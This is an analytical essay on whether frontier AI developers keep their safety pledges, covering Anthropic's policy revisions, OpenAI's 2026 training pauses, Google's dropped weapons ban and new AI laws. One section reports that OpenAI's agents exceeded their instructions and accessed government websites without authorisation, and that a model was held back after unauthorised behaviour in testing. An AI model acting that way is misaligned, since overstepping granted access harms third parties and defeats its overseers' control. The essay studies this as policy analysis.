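Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models had come out before they finished. Meanwhile, American politics had turned against regulation.

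Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the higher safety levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged its strictest security standard, SL5, to be "currently not possible". The report only partly supports this doubt, because the requirement Anthropic had just turned into a recommendation was roughly SL4, one level lower. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

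Karnofsky defended the change more fully. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

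His main argument was that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably make the world less safe, because some companies close behind it would see an opportunity and the least careful developers could set the pace. He also argued that the pause would not work well as a warning. As long as the evidence of danger was ambiguous, Anthropic would look alarmist and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit.

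Karnofsky also thought the old thresholds were distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, at great cost. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models hadn't reached those thresholds, although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions.

A decision from that month shows how this pressure could arise. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its judgement was more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. A critic could say that Anthropic dropped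 the rule just as it was about to apply, although the company had already published a report on the model's sabotage risk and so had done at least some of the work the rule would have required.

Karnofsky is probably right about the pressure, but the same pressure affects any promise to do something expensive if a test comes out badly. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The outside reviewers in version 3.0 are a step in that direction, but they can only publish their opinion. Anthropic calls even this an experiment because no well-established organisations do such work.

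### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that people relied on the promise. When a critic objected online that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the company's models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thinks Anthropic's staff gained public acceptance of their work by giving such assurances.

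Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change. But someone told that the conditions for a pause are "very clear" will naturally expect a pause when those conditions arise.

Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks that Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and agrees with abandoning it, but thinks a company that breaks a promise should be held accountable. Mowshowitz would rather a company withdraw a promise openly than break it silently. He expects Anthropic's change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, though he also credits Anthropic for refusing to back down in a dispute with the Pentagon.

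The critics have the better case on whether Anthropic broke a promise. The policy's rules allowed the change, but a promise does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it before having to act. An exception added in 2024 covered cases where a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used its general right to rewrite the policy instead. In version 3.0, it conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

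Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would drop such policies when they became inconvenient. They were right about the most demanding part of this policy, but Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which had taken many teams a lot of work but which it had found manageable.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, then came to view it more favourably. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a commitment it wouldn't keep. But they worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more by itself, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They argue that if the problem really is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

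### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic has met some of its new goals. By April it had launched the ambitious security research projects it had promised. In October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, nearly three months ahead of schedule according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic deliberately set goals it thought it could achieve, and it judged the results itself.

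Anthropic has also strengthened outside oversight. Since version 3.2, the trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

The most important test so far concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold for this. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Twice the normal rate means two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and better methods together normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective.

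Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed a private version with fewer redactions and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

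On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a filing for its stock-market listing. Zinner found no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. It didn't publish enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check the decision.

Under the old policy, this finding could have seriously disrupted Anthropic's work. In February, Williams and Freund noted that the new threshold matched how Anthropic had previously measured its highest level of AI research ability. Karnofsky had expected that crossing that level would require a pause or slowdown. Under version 3.4, Anthropic instead plans more security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and an outside review of its reports. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold,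 and it relied on a forecast, so we can't be certain that the old promise would have applied. Still, the company reported a result very close to the old trigger less than nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause.

Karnofsky had argued that Anthropic would report danger more honestly once doing so no longer forced it to stop. The company did declare the threshold met before its current models clearly required it to, which lends his argument some support. The critics can reply that the declaration was easy to make because it no longer obliged Anthropic to stop.

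### A delay that the policy didn't require

In June 2026, Anthropic still argued against pausing alone, according to Quartz (2026). It said that a pause by one company would only change who led the field, and that a credible slowdown needed several leading developers in different countries who could check on one another.

By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that efforts to prevent harm needed time to catch up with what the models could do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, still rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, but described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on improving future ones. It is also delaying the main training of its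 next model by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for everyone. Anthropic's own waiting period is at most a quarter as long, which the mathematician Olle Häggström finds hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares frontier development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 km/h is no substitute for stopping the car.

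Still, Anthropic has slowed down somewhat without any rule requiring it to. Someone who read only its pledges would have seen a retreat in February and could have missed the delay in November. The delay is less secure than a written rule because Anthropic can end it as freely as it began it. Anthropic had not yet added the 14-day wait to its policy by 2 December, when its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still listed version 3.4 from July as current.

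### Google's weapons ban and OpenAI's competitor clause

On 4 February 2025, Google published new AI principles without its 2018 bans on certain uses, which included weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a post that day, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims.

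In April 2025, OpenAI loosened its safety framework by adding a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause resembles the exception that Anthropic had adopted six months earlier but has more conditions.

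### Which changes are retreats

Jones's categories for climate targets also work for these pledges: technical recalibration, feasibility reset, and strategic retreat with no credible replacement.

| Change | Type |
|---|---|
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security (May 2025) | Feasibility reset |
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause (February 2026) | Strategic retreat |
| Anthropic turns security against state-backed hackers into an industry recommendation (February 2026) | Feasibility reset |
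| Anthropic rewords its thresholds for biological weapons and AI research (April to July 2026) | Technical recalibration |
| Google removes its ban on weapons and surveillance (February 2025) | Strategic retreat |
| OpenAI adds its competitor clause (April 2025) | Feasibility reset |

Anthropic's promise to pause is the hardest to classify. The company can argue that the change was a reset, because it had expected clearer evidence and more help from governments. It also replaced the promise with new goals and reports. But the Roadmap and the Risk Reports can't hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, as a pause does. A reset would have kept some version of the promise that applied in a close race, such as a time-limited delay. Anthropic's voluntary delay in November suggests that such a promise might have been feasible.

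Anthropic's change to its pledge on security against state-backed hackers is closer to a reset, because the company is paying for research towards the same goal. It will have been a retreat if Anthropic sets itself no higher standard once that research is finished.

Some of the rewording could also be substantive. In February, the threshold for new biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team. By July, the threshold was higher in one respect, because a model had to be able to replace scarce experts, but lower in another, because the weapon needed to be only about as destructive as Covid instead of far worse. Together, these changes show no clear loss of ambition. The threshold for AI research became easier to meet because the new wording lets Anthropic act on a forecast.

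Google's new principles allow work that the old ones ruled out. Many weapons are legal, so respect for international law doesn't cover everything the ban did, though Google might say it does. Google gave reasons for wanting to do more national security work and didn't argue that the ban had become impossible to keep, which makes this a clear retreat.

OpenAI's clause counts as a reset because it changes the terms of the pledge to fit a situation the company doesn't control, and adding it did not in itself lower any safeguard. Using the clause without meeting its conditions would be a retreat.

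### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, found in its July 2026 AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

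Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on published policies, research and news reports, and on a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All three had ignored the survey, so they may have missed credit for work they don't publish. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls.

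The institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their views could easily affect a grade, and a reviewer less worried about catastrophic risk might have given Anthropic a B. Their views matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy. But the finding groups "weakened" with "eliminated", so a company that added an exception counts the same as one that deleted its promise.

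Anthropic ranked first in the reviewers' grades five months after it dropped its promise to pause. The grades covered much more than that promise, and companies that promised less at the outset had less to withdraw.

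## Falling attention or rising competition as the cause

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all pointed to competitors when they loosened their pledges. In the argument from ESG to AI, the cause is instead a loss of attention. The second premise is that ESG commitments faded for this reason, and the fourth is that attention to responsible AI will fall too. The two explanations can be compared because they lead to different predictions about which pledges companies will drop and when.

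### What each explanation predicts

If companies keep their pledges because of public attention, withdrawals should be rare until the press, politicians and the public have lost interest. If competition is the cause, withdrawals should follow a rival's advance or pressure to earn money, even when public interest is at its peak. Competition should also threaten pledges that slow a company down, such as a promise to pause training, more than a promise to publish a report, which hardly delays the next model.

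Some events fit neither explanation. A commitment that applies only once a model crosses a threshold comes under strain when a test shows that the model has crossed it, regardless of public attention or how close competitors are.

### Attention to AI since 2018

Attention to AI ethics can rise or fall separately from attention to AI safety. AI ethics mostly concerns harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance. AI safety, as frontier developers use the term, mostly concerns severe misuse and systems that escape human control.

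Scandals over elections and facial recognition made AI ethics fashionable in about 2018 and 2019. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 put AI of every kind in the news, and governments took up safety in 2023. The White House collected its first pledges from AI companies that July, and Britain held an international safety summit in November. By the Paris summit of February 2025, governments were talking more about growth.

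Counts of earnings-call mentions showed ESG's decline, but they are less useful for measuring attention to responsible AI. Many companies now mention AI on these calls, but usually to describe how they hope to profit from it. The share of S&P 500 companies that disclose a material risk from AI is a closer measure, and it has risen sharply since 2023. However, lawyers write those disclosures, and the figure mixes ethics with safety.

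Attention to safety rose sharply in the second half of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that every major developer had reported cyber incidents by mid-August. Members of Congress were calling for new measures, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to that risk.

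Coxon's resignation prompted another former employee, Benton, to speak up. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that many former colleagues were terrified by the risks of the systems they were building. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026).

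AI was also newly prominent in the November midterm elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots among the subjects candidates raised. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local contests.

So the fourth premise has not come true for AI safety. It still could, since Downs expected alarm to give way to boredom once people saw what a solution would cost. The evidence is thinner for AI ethics. The midterm campaigns suggest that voters care about some present harms, but candidates weren't arguing about biased hiring tools, which are closer to what most companies' AI principles cover.

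### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

The clearest case of a company keeping a safety pledge to its own disadvantage came during this surge. OpenAI first published its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the framework's top threshold, "Critical", if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help.

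On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with a halt to any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High", one level below.

OpenAI had already stopped some training because of July's attack on Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned training run was still on hold.

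OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it.

The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, just under four weeks after the first warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems.

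The timing fits the explanation that companies keep their commitments more strictly when they are getting more attention. OpenAI slowed down within weeks of a publicised incident, while politicians were asking what it would do. It had been less strict in February, when far fewer people were paying attention and it interpreted the framework narrowly to release GPT-5.3-Codex.

Rising competition explains OpenAI's pause poorly, because it should have led the company to press on. OpenAI's releases had fallen behind its rivals' pace, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

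But Astra had also crossed a threshold that OpenAI had set years earlier, which neither account covers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI gives both the incident and the test results as reasons. *Path to Astra* ties the two-week pause to the incident, while the restrictions that began on 7 August followed from the threshold. So the pledge probably explains part of the slowdown, and the incident explains the rest.

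To separate the two causes properly, we would need a model that crossed a threshold when no incident was in the news. The nearest example is from June 2025, when OpenAI's models were approaching the "High" level for biology. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and expanded testing then too, but its account of those steps doesn't mention a pause in training.

We shouldn't read too much into OpenAI's four-week pause. The company decided for itself that Astra had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough, and it is now rewriting the framework. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, still saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they delay for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers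 would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition for staff gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep its commitment.

### The launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It had disclosed that its AI agents were going beyond their instructions, in some cases accessing government websites without authorisation. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The public did not learn of the restart until 23 October, when OpenAI announced that it had tightened security and cut off internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

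During this second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI appears to have cancelled the launch, though Beaumont calls this a delay. The next Astra model it released was GPT-6.2, seven weeks later. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI compared the new model with "its predecessor GPT-6 Astra", which skips version 6.1. OpenAI released smaller GPT-6.1 models in between, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*.

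This time, attention is a better explanation than a newly crossed threshold, because Astra had already reached the top threshold by then. OpenAI held the model back less than three weeks after Coxon's resignation and a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But the model had also behaved badly in testing, and a company might well hold back such a model even when few people were paying attention.

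Competition may have mattered less than it did in August. OpenAI now had a popular model on sale, and demand for Astra was so heavy that by 11 September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Sam Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but the company held GPT-6.1 Astra back without waiting for them.

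### Anthropic's refusal of two military uses

Anthropic kept a different kind of pledge, a ban on certain uses, and the government punished it for doing so. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still forbade using its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

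Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to describe what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he demanded that Anthropic accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and in early March Hegseth formally declared its models a supply-chain risk. The department ordered staff to remove them within 180 days.

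Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the results conflict. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August as unlawful retaliation. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a threat, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might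 shut down during an operation.

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic therefore stands for now, though other agencies may use the company's models. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full court probably would, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

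Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It is suing, so it has reason to put the figure high. The Pentagon contract was worth only $200 million, so most of any loss that large must have come from other customers. Anthropic may not have expected so large a penalty when it refused, but it has known the cost since March and has not given in.

The six American banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance also faced officials who could take away business, and they left within about two months of Trump's election. Anthropic has held out for more than nine months. One difference is that its product is hard to replace. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, government lawyers were defending the designation in court while the administration was working out how to use Mythos, Anthropic's most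 powerful model, against cyber threats.

The simple claim that competition makes companies drop their commitments doesn't fit this case, because Anthropic kept its bans even though a rival took the Pentagon's business almost at once. Attention explains the outcome better, since the dispute was unusually public and a company known for caution would have found it embarrassing to back down. Anthropic itself argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, and it may have kept the bans simply because it believed in them.

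### Eleven decisions compared

The table lists these cases alongside earlier closures and withdrawals. The attention ratings are judgements based on events in the preceding 90 days, a cruder method than counting articles.

| Date | Decision | Subject | Attention beforehand | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Microsoft cuts its Ethics and Society team to about seven people | Ethics | Moderate; artists object to image generators | Executives want OpenAI's models in customers' hands fast |
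| November 2022 | Twitter eliminates its ethical AI team | Ethics | High for Twitter, because of Musk's takeover | Little; the new owner is cutting half the staff |
| November 2023 | Meta splits up its Responsible AI unit | Ethics | High; Biden signs an AI order and Britain holds its summit | Most of the staff move to generative AI products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes its Superalignment team | Safety | High; the European Parliament has passed the AI Act | OpenAI and Google launch products that week |
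| February 2025 | Google drops its ban on weapons and surveillance | Ethics | High for the AI race with China, unclear for ethics | Google cites global competition |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its competitor clause | Safety | Lower; governments are stressing growth | The clause is about less careful rivals |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its general promise to pause | Safety | Mixed; Washington has turned against regulation | Anthropic fears that careless rivals would take the lead |
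| February 2026 | Anthropic keeps its limits on military use | Both | High once the dispute is public | OpenAI makes a deal within hours |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Safety | High after the July incident | OpenAI is behind its rivals' pace |
| September 2026 | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety | Very high after Coxon's resignation | Strong, but OpenAI has a popular model on sale |
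| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | Safety | High around the midterms | Strong; Anthropic is preparing to list its shares |

Seven of the eleven decisions are retreats, and only one of them, OpenAI's competitor clause, clearly followed a drop in attention. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause might count as a second. Microsoft cut its team before ChatGPT appeared and eliminated the rest five months later, even though AI was by then in the news every day.

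Competition played a part in six of the seven retreats, but it was also present in all four cases where a company kept a pledge or slowed down. Competition among developers has been intense for the whole period, so it would have been present during almost any decision they made. It can't by itself explain why they kept some pledges and dropped others.

Attention was high before all four of the decisions to hold firm or slow down, and before three of the seven retreats. Attention may therefore help a pledge survive, though it often isn't enough. But the pattern could easily be due to chance. If the seven high ratings were assigned at random among the eleven decisions, all four favourable decisions would be rated high about one time in nine.

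The choice of cases makes even this hint doubtful. These are well-known decisions, and a company that keeps a pledge when few people are paying attention seldom becomes known for it. Seven of the eleven cases also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the cases are not independent of each other.

A few hand-picked cases can disprove claims that something always happens. Meta's and OpenAI's closures show that AI commitments can lose staff and money without a fall in attention. Anthropic's refusal shows that a pledge can survive even when a rival is ready to take the business. Estimating how much each cause usually contributes would require a much larger sample, including pledges that nobody wrote about.

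All eleven decisions also come from large technology companies. A bank or retailer that uses AI isn't competing to build the next model, so competition gives it less reason to drop its AI principles. But it may also have less reason to keep them once customers and investors stop asking about them. Falling attention could therefore explain what happens at most other companies, even if it doesn't explain the decisions of frontier developers.

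### Which pledges competition threatens

Anthropic's new policy, which no longer included its promise to pause, took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave the company his deadline. Anthropic thus dropped one pledge and defended another within the same week. Its rivals were the same throughout, and overall public interest in AI can hardly have changed.

Competition is a better explanation than public attention for why Anthropic treated the two pledges differently. A pause would have stopped it from building better models while its rivals caught up, whereas the bans on military use lost it customers but let it keep training models. This fits the prediction that competition most threatens pledges that slow a company down. The public may have been watching the Pentagon dispute more closely than the safety policy, but that doesn't explain the timing well, because Holden Karnofsky had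 begun pushing for the policy change a year earlier.

People inside the companies describe the same pressure. Benton wrote that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high". Many safety researchers felt trapped because less conscientious people might replace them if they stopped. Benton was about to join METR, and so had a professional interest in outside checks. But Benton blames the whole industry and gives Anthropic little credit for having had a less severe incident than OpenAI, attributing the difference partly to luck.

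Companies' own statements about competition call for more caution, because an executive who wants to drop an expensive promise will be more comfortable blaming reckless rivals than admitting to wanting the revenue. In Anthropic's case, Karnofsky published detailed reasoning, but the company still gained commercially from his conclusion.

Attention and competition may also work together. Anthropic's promise to pause became much harder to defend once American politicians had turned against regulation, because a pause would then have held back only Anthropic. Benton thinks that developers could restrain themselves together, but that they lack political support and would risk breaking antitrust law. If so, public attention helps this kind of pledge most when it leads to rules that also bind a company's rivals.

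## Law, outside checks and the cost of dropping a pledge

Rules that bind a company's rivals can come from a government or from the industry itself. The American chemical industry wrote its own rules in October 1989, nearly five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The paper uses the industry's rules to test whether an industry can keep its promises when nobody punishes companies that break them.

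### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The industry's main trade association required all its members to adopt the programme, called Responsible Care. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and graded its own progress every year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study it had not expelled any member for falling short.

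Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Some expected companies to join for the sake of their reputations without making the effort. Others thought that new values, shared technical advice and embarrassment in front of other chief executives would improve members' conduct without penalties.

King and Lenox tested the two predictions using the toxic emissions that 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, they divided the pounds of each chemical by the size of spill that requires an emergency report, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business that year.

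The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than others in their lines of business, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but more confident that it did no good. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

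The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members began cutting emissions faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace. This may be because membership made it hard for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones, so campaigners concentrated on companies that hadn't joined.

King and Lenox contrasted this with the American nuclear power industry, whose own safety institute had a much better reputation. Twice the institute gave its assessment of a member to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Nuclear companies also faced less competition than chemical companies. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people who are independent of the industry but can see what companies do.

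By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, its representative told the Duke Chronicle for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report that credited the research with helping bring about the reform.

### Inspections and threats

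Inspections and threats of punishment can have opposite effects on whether companies keep their commitments. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment. A company that commits in order to escape a penalty may have little reason to follow through once it has signed.

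Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were also significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel therefore thought self-regulation could add to ordinary enforcement but not replace it. Regulators don't choose at random which sites to inspect, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

Customers can do part of a regulator's job. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that companies in China with international management certificates varied in how far they complied. Compliance depended partly on how closely customers monitored the companies and whether the companies expected customers to punish violations. A chatbot's users would struggle to do the same, because they can't see how its developer tests for dangerous abilities.

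### Disclosure laws for ESG

Governments have weakened several of the laws behind ESG. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to disclose serious climate risks and certain targets. The rule never took effect. The commission suspended it a month later because of lawsuits and in May 2026 proposed to repeal it, according to Jones.

California has partly filled the gap. Starting in 2026, its law SB 253 requires companies with yearly revenue above $1 billion to disclose their direct emissions and those from the electricity they buy. They must also disclose supply-chain emissions starting in 2027. A second law, SB 261, requires reports on climate-related financial risk, but litigation has put it on hold.

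The European Union still requires large companies to report on sustainability, but its 2026 Omnibus directive limited this duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in yearly turnover. The directive also removed a separate duty to adopt a plan for the transition to a low-carbon economy.

None of these laws requires a company to set a climate target or meet one it has set, and climate targets disappeared more often in countries where environmental disclosure was compulsory. Jones reports that about seven in ten S&P 500 companies had outsiders review their direct and electricity emissions data in 2024, but these reviews check only whether the data are sound, not whether the company will reach its target.

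### Laws on frontier AI

The new AI laws go further in that they can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) applies this rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

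New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar. Its final version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The EU AI Act instead places duties directly on developers of the most capable general models. One way they can show that they comply is by following a voluntary code of practice.

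| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; publish risk assessments with new models | Much the same | Test models, reduce severe risks, protect weights and report serious incidents |
| Who checks | Nobody routinely; a state office receives reports | A new office in the state's financial regulator receives reports and can write rules | The European Commission's AI Office |
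| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
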